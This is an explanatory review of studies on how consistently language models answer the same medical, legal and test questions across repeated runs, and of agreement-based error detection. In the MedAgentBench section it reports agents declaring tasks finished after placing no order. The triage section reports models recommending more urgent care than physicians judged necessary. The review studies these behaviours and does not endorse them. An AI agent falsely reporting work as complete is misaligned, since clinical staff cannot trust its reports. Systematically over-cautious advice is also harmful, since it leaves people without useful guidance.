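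The results are more mixed for questions that call for judgment. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* tested five models on 60 ethics cases, three times each. GPT-5 made the same recommendation every time in 95 percent of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 90 percent and DeepSeek-R1 in 85 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never changed its recommendation in the 59 cases where it gave a usable answer, and neither did Llama-3-8B, a much smaller and older model. Different models agreed only 79 percent of the time, so someone who switched assistants would have been more likely to get conflicting advice than someone who asked the same one again.

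### Triage and risk scores

In triage, changing a patient's category changes how soon they get care. In September 2023, Franc, Hertelendy and colleagues gave GPT-4 descriptions of 391 simulated casualties for *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage* (2024). They paired each description with each of nine differently worded instructions and ran every pairing ten times. GPT-4 had to answer with a color: red for immediate treatment, yellow for delayed treatment, green for people who can walk, or black for people not expected to survive.

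The model gave the same color in all ten runs for 49.3 percent of the 3,519 combinations. For 99 combinations, it answered red in at least one run and black in at least one other. Overall, 63.9 percent of its answers matched the reference color.

Two disaster-medicine specialists who triaged the same casualties separately agreed on 88.2 percent of them. This is not directly comparable with GPT-4's 49.3 percent, which requires ten answers to match, while the specialists' figure requires only two. If every unstable combination split nine to one, two runs of GPT-4 would agree about 90 percent of the time, slightly more often than the specialists did. If they all split evenly between two colors, two runs would agree about 72 percent of the time. The paper gives only the range of colors for each combination, so its results do not show whether GPT-4 or the pair of specialists was more consistent.

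In *ChatGPT provides inconsistent risk-stratification of patients with atraumatic chest pain*, Heston and Lewis (2024) reported even less agreement. They uploaded a file of 10,000 simulated patients to ChatGPT-4 in five separate sessions and asked for a risk score and the most likely diagnosis for each. The file contained 44 facts about each patient, such as age and type of pain, but no test results. All five sessions agreed on the broad category of diagnosis, such as cardiovascular or pulmonary, for only 5 percent of patients. At least three agreed for 56 percent.

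In each of the five sessions, ChatGPT-4 chose one set of weights for the 44 facts and used it to score all 10,000 patients. If pressing on the chest reproduced the pain, for example, three sessions raised the risk score slightly and two lowered it. The study is therefore closer to five runs of one task, designing a scoring formula, than to 50,000 separate medical judgments, and the large number of patients makes the result look better supported than it is. It is still a serious warning for anyone who uploads a spreadsheet of patients, because one unstable choice can affect every row.

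The abstract's most prominent figures, 45 and 48 percent, measure how often ChatGPT-4's score differed from TIMI and HEART, two standard scores for the risk of a cardiac event. They do not measure disagreement between sessions.

Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, compared 22 ChatGPT models on a related task, advising people how urgently to seek care. The 45 cases came from people who had described their symptoms online. Each model chose between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care ten times per case at default settings. Agreement between runs did not improve steadily with newer models, but it rose from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2. In all three versions in that range, agreement was lower with reasoning turned on.

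| Model | Kappa without reasoning | Kappa with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.93 | 0.85 |

Of the 22 models, only GPT-4.5-preview never gave both right and wrong answers to the same case across repeated runs. The reasoning model o4-mini-high gave both on 20 of the 45 cases.

The more stable models were not necessarily more accurate. GPT-5.2 with reasoning was wrong in 217 of its 450 runs, and in 216 of those it recommended more urgent care than two physicians had judged necessary. A model that tells nearly everyone to see a doctor can be very consistent but gives little help to someone deciding whether to go.

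Kopka and colleagues also tried combining the ten answers. Taking the most common one did not help on average, while taking the least urgent one raised accuracy by 4 percentage points. This worked because the models were usually too cautious, but it could be dangerous in a real emergency. GPT-5 failed to recognize an emergency in 2 of 20 runs without reasoning and in 3 of 20 with it, so taking its least urgent answer would have missed at least one of the study's two emergencies in each setting.

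A fixed procedure may reduce instability. *ALLMTS* (2026) describes a triage system that selects a medical guideline and works through it. In ten runs of the same 50 scenarios, the system chose the correct urgency band every time for 47 scenarios and gave mixed results for the other three. A comparison system that searched the web changed its answer on 13 of the 50. But most of the gain in consistency may come from supplying the guideline, because a version that only read the guideline was nearly as consistent as the full system.

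Two models can be about equally accurate and still differ greatly in stability. *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students* used a GPT model and a Gemini model to predict which of 2,258 students would screen positive on a scale called the SDS. Over ten runs at a temperature of 0.1, the GPT model gave mixed answers for 23.6 percent of students and the Gemini model for 1.5 percent, although their accuracy scores were almost identical. The two models used different prompting methods, which may account for some of the gap. In a smaller test with five runs, lowering the temperature from 0.1 to zero reduced the GPT model's rate only slightly, from 16.5 to 15.5 percent.

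### Software agents that place orders

An agent can look up a patient's record and order a test or a drug, as well as give advice. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 50 tasks from MedAgentBench, a test in which agents work with a simulated hospital record system. They ran each task five times without changes at each of two temperatures. They then compared the orders, including where the agent sent them, and whether the benchmark marked each run as a pass or a fail.

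| Result over five runs | Qwen, 0.05 | Qwen, 0.7 | Llama, 0.05 | Llama, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an order in at least one run | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Tasks with differing orders | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Pairwise disagreement on those with an order | 8% | 29% | 33% | 78% |
| Tasks with an order in some runs but not others | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Tasks with different clinical content | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |

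At a temperature of 0.7, the Llama agent's orders differed between runs on all 43 tasks where it placed any. The clinical content changed on 28 of them. The code for the test or procedure varied on 23 tasks, a recorded value on 18, the medication on 5 and the dose on 3. Some tasks had more than one of these changes.

Missing orders may be harder for staff to notice than wrong ones. On 26 tasks, the Llama agent placed an order in some runs and none in others. It placed no order in 72 runs of those tasks, and it declared the task finished in 61 of the 72. A few types of task call for an order only if a laboratory result meets a condition, so in some of these cases the agent may have been right to place no order, and the orders in other runs may have been unnecessary.

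Other orders went to the wrong address in the record system. MedAgentBench does not carry out orders, and it returns a success message for any order in a readable format. To test whether the address mattered, the researchers sent the same order to the correct and incorrect addresses on the actual server software, which created the order at one and rejected it at the other. An agent in the benchmark would have received a success message both times, so nothing would have prompted it to try again.

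The pass-or-fail marks did not show much of this variation. On 22 of the 43 tasks, the benchmark recorded a failure in all five runs even though the agent's orders differed between runs.

These results are weak evidence about stronger agents. The Llama agent passed only 18 percent of its runs at this temperature, and no agent passed a task five times while varying what it ordered. The experiment shows that weak agents fail in different ways, but it doesn't establish that capable agents succeed inconsistently. Both models had fewer than ten billion parameters, and the researchers compressed them to four bits per weight to run on a single consumer GPU. The tasks were the first ten of each type, not a random sample.

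Compression was probably not the only cause. When the researchers reran Qwen at eight bits per weight, its orders still differed on the same ten tasks, but it stopped sending them to different addresses and more often left them out.

The random draw was the main source of variation in this setup. With greedy decoding (temperature zero) and one request at a time, 20 repeated calls always produced identical text. When the server was also handling other requests, 4 of 12 test conditions produced more than one text. This test compared short written answers, so it does not show that a busy server would change an order. But a hospital whose agent serves many clinicians at once could not assume that temperature zero would make the agent repeatable.

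### How much doctors vary

Doctors also disagree about identical cases, often more than a model's answers vary between runs. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) asked 12 models to make the same set of clinical decisions ten times each at temperature 1. It measured variation with entropy, which for a two-way choice is 0 if all answers match and 1 if they split evenly. The median entropy was 0 for 11 of the 12 models and 0.855 across a panel of physicians, which corresponds to a split of about 72 to 28.

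In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026), models and physicians rated preventive measures for two patients, and the models' ratings again varied less. The median standard deviation was 0.40 to 0.55 for the models and 0.77 to 1.39 for the physicians, depending on the scenario. Both groups' ratings varied more when the scenario allowed only a short visit.

People can also get different results from a simple formula. In *Discrepancy Between Clinician and Research Assistant in TIMI Score Calculation (TRIAGED CPU)*, emergency clinicians and researchers calculated TIMI scores for 501 patients with chest pain. Their scores matched for 213 patients, or 42.5 percent. ChatGPT-4 matched the correct TIMI score in 55 percent of cases in Heston and Lewis's study, but its task was easier because it received the seven facts already coded, while the clinicians and researchers had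 to establish them for real patients.

None of these comparisons shows that a model is steadier than an individual doctor. Panel members disagree because they differ in training, experience and values, while repeated runs all come from one model. The closest human equivalent to repeated runs would be a doctor judging the same case twice without remembering the first answer, which none of these studies tested.

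A model's consistency can also hide disagreement among physicians. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* found no evidence that models changed their decisions more often on the cases that divided physicians. A patient could ask one of these models ten times and get the same recommendation each time, without learning that a quarter of doctors would have advised the opposite.

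## Repeated-run studies of legal answers

When appeal judges disagree about a case, the judge in the minority usually publishes a dissent. These dissents make it easy to find legal questions on which experts disagree, and those questions are a demanding test of whether a model will name the same winner when asked again.

### Five hundred cases that split the judges

US federal appeals courts, one level below the Supreme Court, usually hear cases in panels of three judges. For their early 2025 test, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme collected 500 decisions in which one judge dissented. They left out very short opinions, which tend to be decided on procedure; very long ones, which are hard to condense; and lawsuits under state law, which differs from state to state.

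OpenAI's o1 model reduced each case to five paragraphs, three on the facts and one on each side's best arguments. It also changed the names, because the models had almost certainly seen the original opinions in training. The researchers told o1 to make the two sides' arguments equally strong and to give no hint of the outcome. They put each question to three models 20 times at temperature zero. Each time, they asked the model to think step by step, then asked it in a follow-up message to name a single winner. They also ran o1 on 50 of the questions at temperature 1, which OpenAI fixes for that model.

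| Model | Unstable questions | Chance that two runs name different winners | Answers matching the court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% (± 2.7) | 1–6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% (± 4.3) | 4–23% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% (± 4.4) | 5–27% | 46.4% |
| o1 (50 questions) | 28% (± 12) | 3–15% | not reported |

The third column gives the range of pairwise disagreement consistent with the second column. The lower figure assumes that every unstable question split 19 to 1, and the upper figure assumes that every one split 10 to 10. For GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, the true figure is probably in the lower part of the range, because a disproportionate number of their unstable questions got nearly unanimous answers.

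o1 was unstable less often than GPT-4o, even though its temperature allowed random draws. If the two models were equally unstable, a gap this large would appear about 4 percent of the time with a sample of 50. Longer reasoning may have made o1 steadier, but Blair-Stanek and Van Durme could not test this on a closed model.

All four models are now obsolete. The questions and code are public, but no one appears to have published a rerun on 2026 models. Some of those models do not accept a temperature of zero, so a new test would have to resemble the one on o1.

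### Sound reasoning for opposite winners

A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had picked different winners for the same question. The expert found none of the analyses unsound, but they weighed the arguments or interests differently. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme do not report how many pairs the expert read.

Their main example comes from a 1994 case against the state of Colorado. Two lawyers and the director of a recovery program had used criminal justice records to find people charged with traffic and alcohol offenses and mail them advertisements. A new state law closed the records to anyone who planned to use them for direct solicitation. The three refused to sign a statement that they would not solicit, lost access, and sued on free speech grounds.

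In the summary, Colorado argues that the Constitution guarantees no general right to government information and that people who have only been charged deserve privacy. The challengers argue that criminal proceedings are traditionally open and that the Constitution protects advertising too. Under a 1980 Supreme Court decision, a restriction on commercial speech must go no further than the state's interest requires. The law met this standard according to the runs that favored Colorado, but not according to those that favored the challengers.

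Claude 3.5's answers to this question split 11 to 9, GPT-4o's split 12 to 8, and Gemini 1.5's split evenly. Someone who asked any of these models twice had about an even chance of getting answers that named different winners.

Only 24 of the 500 questions were unstable for all three models, though this was about twice the 11.5 expected if the models' instability were unrelated. The correlations between the models' stability scores were also low, from 0.12 to 0.18. Most of the instability was therefore specific to each model, so a question that one model answers consistently may get conflicting answers from another.

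These low correlations are weaker evidence than they seem that instability has little to do with a question's difficulty. Every question in the set had divided a panel of judges, so there were no easy ones for comparison. A mix of easy and hard questions would probably have produced higher correlations.

### Agreement with the courts

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme report that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 matched the courts slightly more often than chance and Gemini 1.5 less often, all by statistically significant margins. They calculate a margin of error of about one percentage point by treating each model's 10,000 answers as independent, but 20 runs of one question mostly repeat the same answer. If each of the 500 questions is counted once instead, the margin for Claude 3.5 is about four points, so its 52.9 percent agreement with the courts is consistent with guessing, and the other two results are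 borderline.

The models agreed with one another on 70 to 79 percent of answers, far more often than they agreed with the judges. One possible explanation is that the case summaries favored one party, despite the instruction to keep the sides balanced, while the judges had the full record. Another is that the models learned similar habits from similar training. Someone who switched from Claude 3.5 to GPT-4o would still have gotten a conflicting answer about 21 percent of the time, several times as often as someone who asked Claude 3.5 again.

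### Whether this amounts to tossing a coin

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare the models to James Shull, a Virginia judge who settled a hard child custody case with a coin toss. The state's Supreme Court removed him from the bench. The comparison rests on the principle that courts should treat like cases alike, which a model fails to follow when it gives conflicting answers to the same case.

A defender of the models can reply that these questions have no settled answer. If one judge in three sided with the losing party, it is reasonable for a model to do so sometimes. Unlike a coin toss, the model also gives sound reasons each time.

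However, a model's ability to give sound reasons for both results counts against using it as a judge. If the analysis could have supported either party, it does not explain why one party won on a given run. A rounding difference or a random draw decided the result. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that models can produce persuasive legal prose without the reasoning that makes a court's decision legitimate. Opposed and equally sound analyses from one model illustrate their point.

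The defense that variation is an honest signal of legal doubt also implies that the models should have varied much more. If a model's runs split as the panel did, with two thirds for the majority's side, the chance that all 20 would agree is about 0.03 percent, so nearly all 500 questions would be unstable. Claude 3.5, the most stable model, named the same winner in every run on 447 of them. Its variation therefore gave the least warning that these cases were close, even though it matched the courts barely more often than guessing would.

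Judges are inconsistent too. The National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) argues that human inconsistency tends to follow identifiable patterns, such as fatigue or political views, while a model's variation is random noise with no visible trigger. This difference partly favors the models, because anyone can expose random noise by running the question again, whereas a judge's political leaning would probably affect a second decision in the same way as the first.

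The coin-toss comparison is fair for a model used to decide cases, because whether a litigant wins should not depend on which run the court used. It is less fair for a model used to give advice, since a good lawyer would tell the client that such a case could go either way. The models' full analyses may have included that caveat before the follow-up message forced a choice, but the experiment did not measure how often they did.

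The instability rates also don't carry over to ordinary legal questions. The instruction to balance the arguments probably pushed many cases closer to a tie than they were in court, which would make the models less stable. Any accidental tilt by o1 toward one side would have made them more stable. Real users also rarely supply both sides' best arguments. A model that has to find the arguments itself may find different ones on each run, which this experiment could not detect.

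### Settled and contested law

Mik (2024), in *Caveat Lector*, separates legal questions with one verifiable answer, such as the year a court decided a case, from questions on which competent lawyers can disagree. Tests reported by the National Law Review suggest that models answer the first kind much more consistently. The tests ran each task 1,000 times on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, with settings chosen to maximize consistency. An answer counted as consistent only if both its reasoning and its conclusion matched.

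| Type of task | Simpler version | More complex version |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (multiple-choice, as in a bar exam) | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Analysis (applying law to new facts) | 62–92% | 17–61% |
| Research (finding and citing authorities) | 21–75% | below 26% |

These categories differ in the type of task as well as in how settled the law is. A research task allows far more possible answers than a multiple-choice question, and two lists of cases can differ without conflicting. The 1,000 runs precisely measure how consistent the answers to each task are, but not how well those tasks represent legal work in general.

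The complex versions also had more and longer parts, and instability compounds across parts as it does across a chain of decisions. The article recommends splitting long requests into single questions. This should make each reply more consistent, but if the parts are no more stable when asked alone, the advice as a whole is just as likely to change.

Two studies from 2026 show instability even when the model has been given a document containing the answer. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model listed the legal issues in 50 court judgments twice, producing 78 issues in one run and 83 in the other. A tax-law expert matched 63 issues across the two lists, for an agreement score of 78.3 percent (twice the number of matches divided by the total in both lists). Within the matched issues, agreement on which legal sources the judgment cited was only 73.2 percent. The two runs differed on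 citations as much as the model differed from human annotators.

*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested models on 30 contract-reading questions with known answers, asking each question three times in each of four formats. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave conflicting answers in 6 of 90 comparisons in one format and 9 of 90 in another. The JEV model gave conflicting answers in 4 of 90 comparisons in both formats. Each model answered 21 of the 30 questions correctly all twelve times. The researchers counted these questions separately from those on which a model repeated the same wrong label.

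Contracts also provide the best evidence that models can agree on a legal question and be right. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) removed a negotiated term from real contracts, described an event that would have triggered it, and asked people and language models to predict what the parties had agreed to. Ordinary people were right about half the time, practicing lawyers 59 percent of the time, and language models 88 percent of the time. Different models with different prompts kept giving the same answer.

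The models were almost always right when the missing term was commercially normal, but only about 60 percent of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. They may therefore agree partly because they all tend to fill in the usual term. Arbel and Hoffman varied the models and prompts, so their result does not directly measure agreement between identical runs.

### Everyday legal questions

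Most people ask questions such as how much notice a landlord must give or whether they can still return a purchase, rather than questions about split appeals. The legal rule is often a standard, such as "reasonable" notice, instead of a fixed number.

In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models 25 legal questions about what is reasonable, repeating each question 20 times per model at temperature 1. They asked for a number with no explanation, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering for repairs, or how many months an employer can bar a former employee from working for competitors. They also surveyed 500 people. The models' answers generally stayed within the range of the human answers but varied less, and the models occasionally treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule.

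The study cannot show how often a model gives a stray answer, because the researchers removed outliers before the analysis. When most of a model's 20 answers to a question were identical, they dropped any answer more than three standard deviations from the average. If 19 answers are 24 hours and one is 48, the 48 is more than four standard deviations from the average, so it is dropped and the model appears perfectly consistent. Dropping outliers is reasonable for comparing typical answers from models and people, but those outliers matter most to someone who asks only once.

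Even when each model answers an open question consistently, the answer can depend heavily on which model a person uses. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which models advised on whether to break a contract when a better offer arrives and the other party can be fully compensated. In the baseline test, GPT-5 advised breaking it every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so only 3.9 percent of the time. At those rates, two Claude answers would conflict at most about 7.5 percent of the time, and a GPT-5 answer would conflict with a Claude answer about 96 percent of the time.

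### What a word ordinarily means

US judges often interpret a law or contract by asking how an ordinary speaker would understand its words. Judge Newsom, whose defense of variation is discussed above, has put such questions to chatbots, and researchers have since tested whether the answers are reliable. Much of their evidence concerns whether the answers change when a question is reworded.

In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 insurance scenarios and asked whether the policy covered the loss, using nine versions of the question. Some versions reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes", and others added a negation. Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same judgment on all nine versions. Most of the models were small or had little training beyond text prediction, but even GPT-4 gave consistent judgments on only 5 of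 the 138 scenarios. The researchers mention a 2026 follow-up in which GPT-5 with reasoning was relatively robust to rewording, though its judgments still did not track people's well.

Purushothama and colleagues read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly from the model instead of collecting repeated answers, so none of these figures measures identical reruns, but the probabilities can be used to estimate how often reruns would conflict. In one scenario, a sculptor fills an upstairs bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers water escaping from an "internal source". GPT-4's probability for coverage was 85 percentage points higher than its probability against. If those two answers account for all the probability, the split is 92.5 to 7.5, and two runs at temperature 1 would conflict about 14 percent of the time. Only 17 percent of people agreed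 with the model's more likely answer, that the policy covered the damage.

Three of the smaller models gave the same judgment in all 138 scenarios when asked the plain yes-or-no question. They would look perfectly stable in a repeated-run test, even though their answers apparently did not depend on the facts.

Grimmelman and colleagues liken this use of a chatbot to a consumer survey with one respondent and improvised questions. Running the question 20 times does not fully answer the objection, because it is closer to interviewing the same respondent 20 times than to interviewing 20 people. Kruse (2026) proposes simulating the whole survey instead. He had GPT-4o play 2,835 people with realistic demographic profiles and found no statistically significant difference between the simulated answers and those of real participants in an earlier study. He also fixes the prompt so a party cannot reword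 the question until it gets the answer it wants. Variation between answers is useful in this design because the result is the distribution of answers, not any single reply. A court would still need to know whether a second simulation gives the same distribution, and whether the method works for words no one has surveyed.

### Several defensible answers on a lawyer's desk

The National Law Review article opens with two law firm associates who ask the same AI tool whether a non-compete clause is enforceable. One gets cases that support enforcement and the other gets cases that suggest the clause is too broad, so the partner receives two memos with opposite conclusions.

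Mik considers what a lawyer should do with several answers like these. They could all be wrong, but on an open question some or all of them could be legally tenable. The lawyer would then have to check each one, which may take more work than the tool saves. Asking other lawyers may not help, because they could disagree too. Mik wrote before reasoning models were available, but the argument applies whenever a question has more than one defensible answer, however good the model is.

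The extra work isn't entirely wasted, since a lawyer has to prepare for the other side's arguments anyway. Clients and other readers without legal training are worse off. Mik expects them to accept any answer that sounds plausible and uses fluent legal language, and the answer in either memo would qualify.

It remains unclear how often commercial legal products give conflicting answers. The National Law Review article argues that they inherit the instability of the general models they run on, but its author tested only the general models. *Hallucination-Free* (Magesh, 2025) evaluated research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters for made-up content, which does not show whether the same query would produce the same advice twice. These tools search a legal database before they answer, which could make their answers more consistent if each run retrieves the same cases, or less consistent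 if a small change in the search retrieves different ones.

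## Tests of agreement between runs as a sign of a correct answer

Someone who asks a question five times and gets the same answer may take that as a sign that it is right. Developers have built the same idea into software that runs a question repeatedly and uses the level of agreement to choose an answer or warn of an error. For many chat models, agreement between runs is higher than accuracy, so researchers have to measure how well it predicts a correct answer.

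### Majority voting

The simplest method has three steps:

1. Run the question several times at a temperature above zero.
2. Extract the final answer from each run and ignore the working.
3. Return the most common answer.

Wang and colleagues introduced checking agreement between runs of a language model in 2022, under the name "self-consistency". The reasoning was that a model can reach the right answer by several routes, while its mistakes tend to lead to different answers. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* reports that the method gave substantial gains over greedy decoding. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) argues that it suited weaker models, whose runs often disagreed. Newer models' runs are often nearly identical, so the paper recommends saving the extra runs for difficult problems.

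Voting makes the model's most likely answer even more likely to be chosen, whether that answer is right or wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each run is right 60 percent of the time. The majority of five runs is right 68 percent of the time. If each run is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right 32 percent of the time. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, voting would not change the expected score.

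Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested voting across five runs on each of 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. GPT-5 gave the same answer all five times on 92.8 percent of the questions, and voting raised its accuracy from 97.3 to 99.0 percent. The other five large models gained between 0.4 and 1.2 points. Two small models gained 3.9 and 4.9 points, but in one of them voting corrected 98 wrong answers and made 58 correct ones wrong.

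In Ku's study, GPT-5 got about 28 questions wrong in its first run, and voting across the five runs corrected 18 of them, so at most 10 of those errors can have appeared in every run. For GPT-5, then, the counts do not support Ku's conclusion that the leading models usually repeat their wrong answers in all five runs, leaving nothing for voting to correct. The gain from voting looks small because GPT-5 made so few errors in the first run.

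### Checking claims and grouping answers by meaning

Voting works when software can easily tell whether two answers match, but it is hard to apply to paragraphs. Researchers have developed two other methods for those.

SelfCheckGPT (Manakul et al., 2023) checks an answer one sentence at a time. For a biography, it generates several more from the same prompt and tests whether they contradict each sentence of the original. If the original gives a birth year of 1931 and most of the others give different years, that sentence gets a poor score. The method can flag one doubtful claim in an otherwise stable answer.

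*Semantic entropy* measures how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, describe the procedure:

1. Generate several answers to the same question.
2. Put the first answer in a group of its own.
3. Compare each later answer with a representative of each existing group. If a language-inference model judges that each implies the other, add the answer to that group. If it matches none of them, start a new group.
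4. Work out the share *p* of answers in each group and calculate the entropy, −Σ*p* log₂ *p*.

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" go into the same group because they mean the same thing.

| Meaning | Answers | Share (*p*) | −*p* log₂ *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 6 | 0.6 | 0.442 |
| Sydney | 3 | 0.3 | 0.521 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.1 | 0.332 |
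| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 1.295 |

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 3.32 if they all differed in meaning. The software flags an answer as doubtful if the entropy is above a chosen limit. But entropy measures only how spread out the answers are, not whether they are correct, so it would still be 1.295 if six answers were Sydney, three were Canberra and one was something else.

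Farquhar and colleagues reported in 2024 that semantic entropy can detect some false answers, which they call confabulations, and that it also works on new questions. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that confabulations are only some of the false statements models make.

Researchers usually score such methods by AUROC, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. Li and colleagues measured scores of 0.66 to 0.78 for semantic entropy on three small open-weight models and three sets of questions. Two versions of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.55 to 0.69 on one of the models.

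The result also depends on how well software judges meaning, which seems harder for everyday requests. Wu and colleagues had 2,976 people rate the similarity of pairs of answers and compared their ratings with four automatic scores. For two of the three models tested, the correlations were 0.82 to 0.91 on reading-comprehension questions but only 0.58 to 0.70 on prompts from real chatbot users. None of the four scores was the two-way implication test used in semantic entropy, so semantic entropy may do better.

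### How often agreeing answers are wrong

Users would learn more from comparing the error rate when answers agree with the rate when they don't. Four studies provide enough data for this comparison, although two of them changed the prompt instead of rerunning it. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) gave two models finance questions, along with reworded, reordered or translated versions. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models* (Hariprasad, 2026) gave small models medical questions in five prompt styles.

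| Model and questions | What counts as agreement | Wrong overall | Wrong when answers agree | Wrong when they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, law school admission (Ku) | All five runs match | 2.7% | at most 1% | at least 24% |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, finance (Zhang and colleagues) | Consistency score of 0.8 or more across variants | 8.7% | 5.8% | 34% |
| GPT-4.1, graduate-level science (Ding) | At least 80% of 50 runs match | 52% | 48% | 65% |
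| Gemma 2, medical licensing (Hariprasad) | All five prompt styles match | 60% | 61% | 59% |

Agreement between runs was a strong sign of a correct answer for GPT-5, which was nearly always right anyway, but not for Gemma 2, which was usually wrong. The studies differ in too many ways to show that accuracy alone explains this. Still, someone who gets five identical answers can't tell from those answers alone whether their agreement is evidence that they are correct.

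Agreement between runs can be a useful signal and still miss most errors. In the finance study, 60 percent of the wrong answers were in the high-agreement group, mainly because that group contained 90 percent of all answers. A company that accepted only those answers would cut its error rate by about a third.

Zhang and colleagues also report that the share of answers that were both consistent and wrong barely changed when they tightened the threshold. They take this as a sign of a deep-seated problem, but it is partly a result of their scoring. They usually compared four answers at a time, and a three-to-one split scores 0.59, so nearly any threshold between 0.6 and 1 requires all four to match.

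Greater consistency doesn't make agreement a better sign of a correct answer. Ding also ran 48 of the science questions ten times each on newer Claude models. Opus 4.7 was the most consistent, but its high-agreement answers were wrong 36 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for Sonnet 4.6. With so few questions, the gap is uncertain. Some questions may also have had the wrong answer marked as correct, which would inflate all the error rates in this test.

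Agreement between runs can still help decide how many runs to pay for. In a simulation using Ding's data, stopping once the answers had converged took 60 percent fewer runs than always collecting 50, with the same error rate. Sending low-agreement questions to a more expensive model worked less well, with at most 36 percent right, while the mid-priced GPT-4.1 mini got 40 percent right on its own.

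### Errors that repeat every time

Gemma 2, a model with two billion parameters, gave the same wrong answer in all five prompt styles on 77 of the 200 medical licensing questions Hariprasad tested. Hariprasad calls this "reliable incorrectness" and warns that a doctor could mistake the repetition for confidence.

The study varied the prompt style and did not rerun identical prompts, so the 77 questions are not a count of errors that recurred across reruns. It used temperature zero, on the assumption that an identical prompt would always get an identical reply. It also limited replies to ten tokens, too few for reasoning. A small model that must name a letter immediately may answer based on a bias, such as one toward a particular position in the list.

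Ding tested for that habit by shuffling the options. GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content across the different orders on only 56 percent of 48 questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's did on 35 percent. Identical reruns cannot reveal this problem because they keep the options in the same order. The problem may be much smaller in models that reason before answering. When Ku shuffled the law school questions, GPT-5 switched between right and wrong on only 5 of the 1,037.

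In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared a model's temperature-zero answer with 15 more answers to the same prompt at temperature 0.5. They called an error "self-consistent" if all 16 answers had the same meaning. On four open-weight models, semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 at detecting errors that varied between runs, but only 0.36 to 0.54 at detecting self-consistent errors.

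The low scores follow almost directly from the definition. If every run gives the same wrong answer, the entropy is about zero, so the answer looks at least as safe as any correct one. In models from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between runs became much rarer as size increased, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. If that pattern continues, reruns will catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. But most of GPT-5's first-run errors on the law school questions did vary, so the pattern may not hold for newer reasoning models.

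Runs can agree on a wrong answer simply because the model has a strong tendency to give that answer to that question. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* tested this by estimating the tendency from some batches of runs and simulating independent answers from it. For five open-weight models, the simulation reproduced nearly all the agreement in other batches whose most common answer was wrong. For the GPT-4.1 family, it reproduced 81 to 93 percent of the agreement on science questions and 59 to 78 percent on competition mathematics. The GPT-4.1 runs came from 53 people who wrote their own prompts, which may explain the rest. When a model has such a tendency, adding runs makes the wrong majority larger and more convincing.

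A second model may catch errors that the first one repeats. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6 percent of the time. They trained a detector on the internal activity of both the original model and a second model as the second one read the answer. The detector scored 0.81 to 0.93 on self-consistent errors when trained and tested on the same kind of questions. But the detector needs access to the models' internals, which users of commercial assistants don't have.

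Models from different companies can share mistakes. In Ding's test, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got 14 science questions wrong, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. Their preferences for certain answer letters would have produced about 5 matches. This result is compatible with that of Tan and colleagues, who used open-ended answers, because multiple-choice questions offer fewer ways to be wrong. Agreement between two models on a multiple-choice question is therefore weaker evidence of a correct answer than it would be if their errors were independent.

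### Models that approve their own work

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* links greater self-consistency to more mistakes, but there the term means that a model approves its own work, not that its reruns agree. In the paper's tests, a model first produces something that should meet a condition, such as a valid example of a medical concept, and then judges whether the result meets that condition.

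The researchers scored ten models on 12 such tests and compared the results with how often each model reproduced clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. More consistent models reproduced more of these mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for scores on a medical examination. An increase of 0.1 in the consistency score was associated with about 12 percent higher odds of reproducing a mistake.

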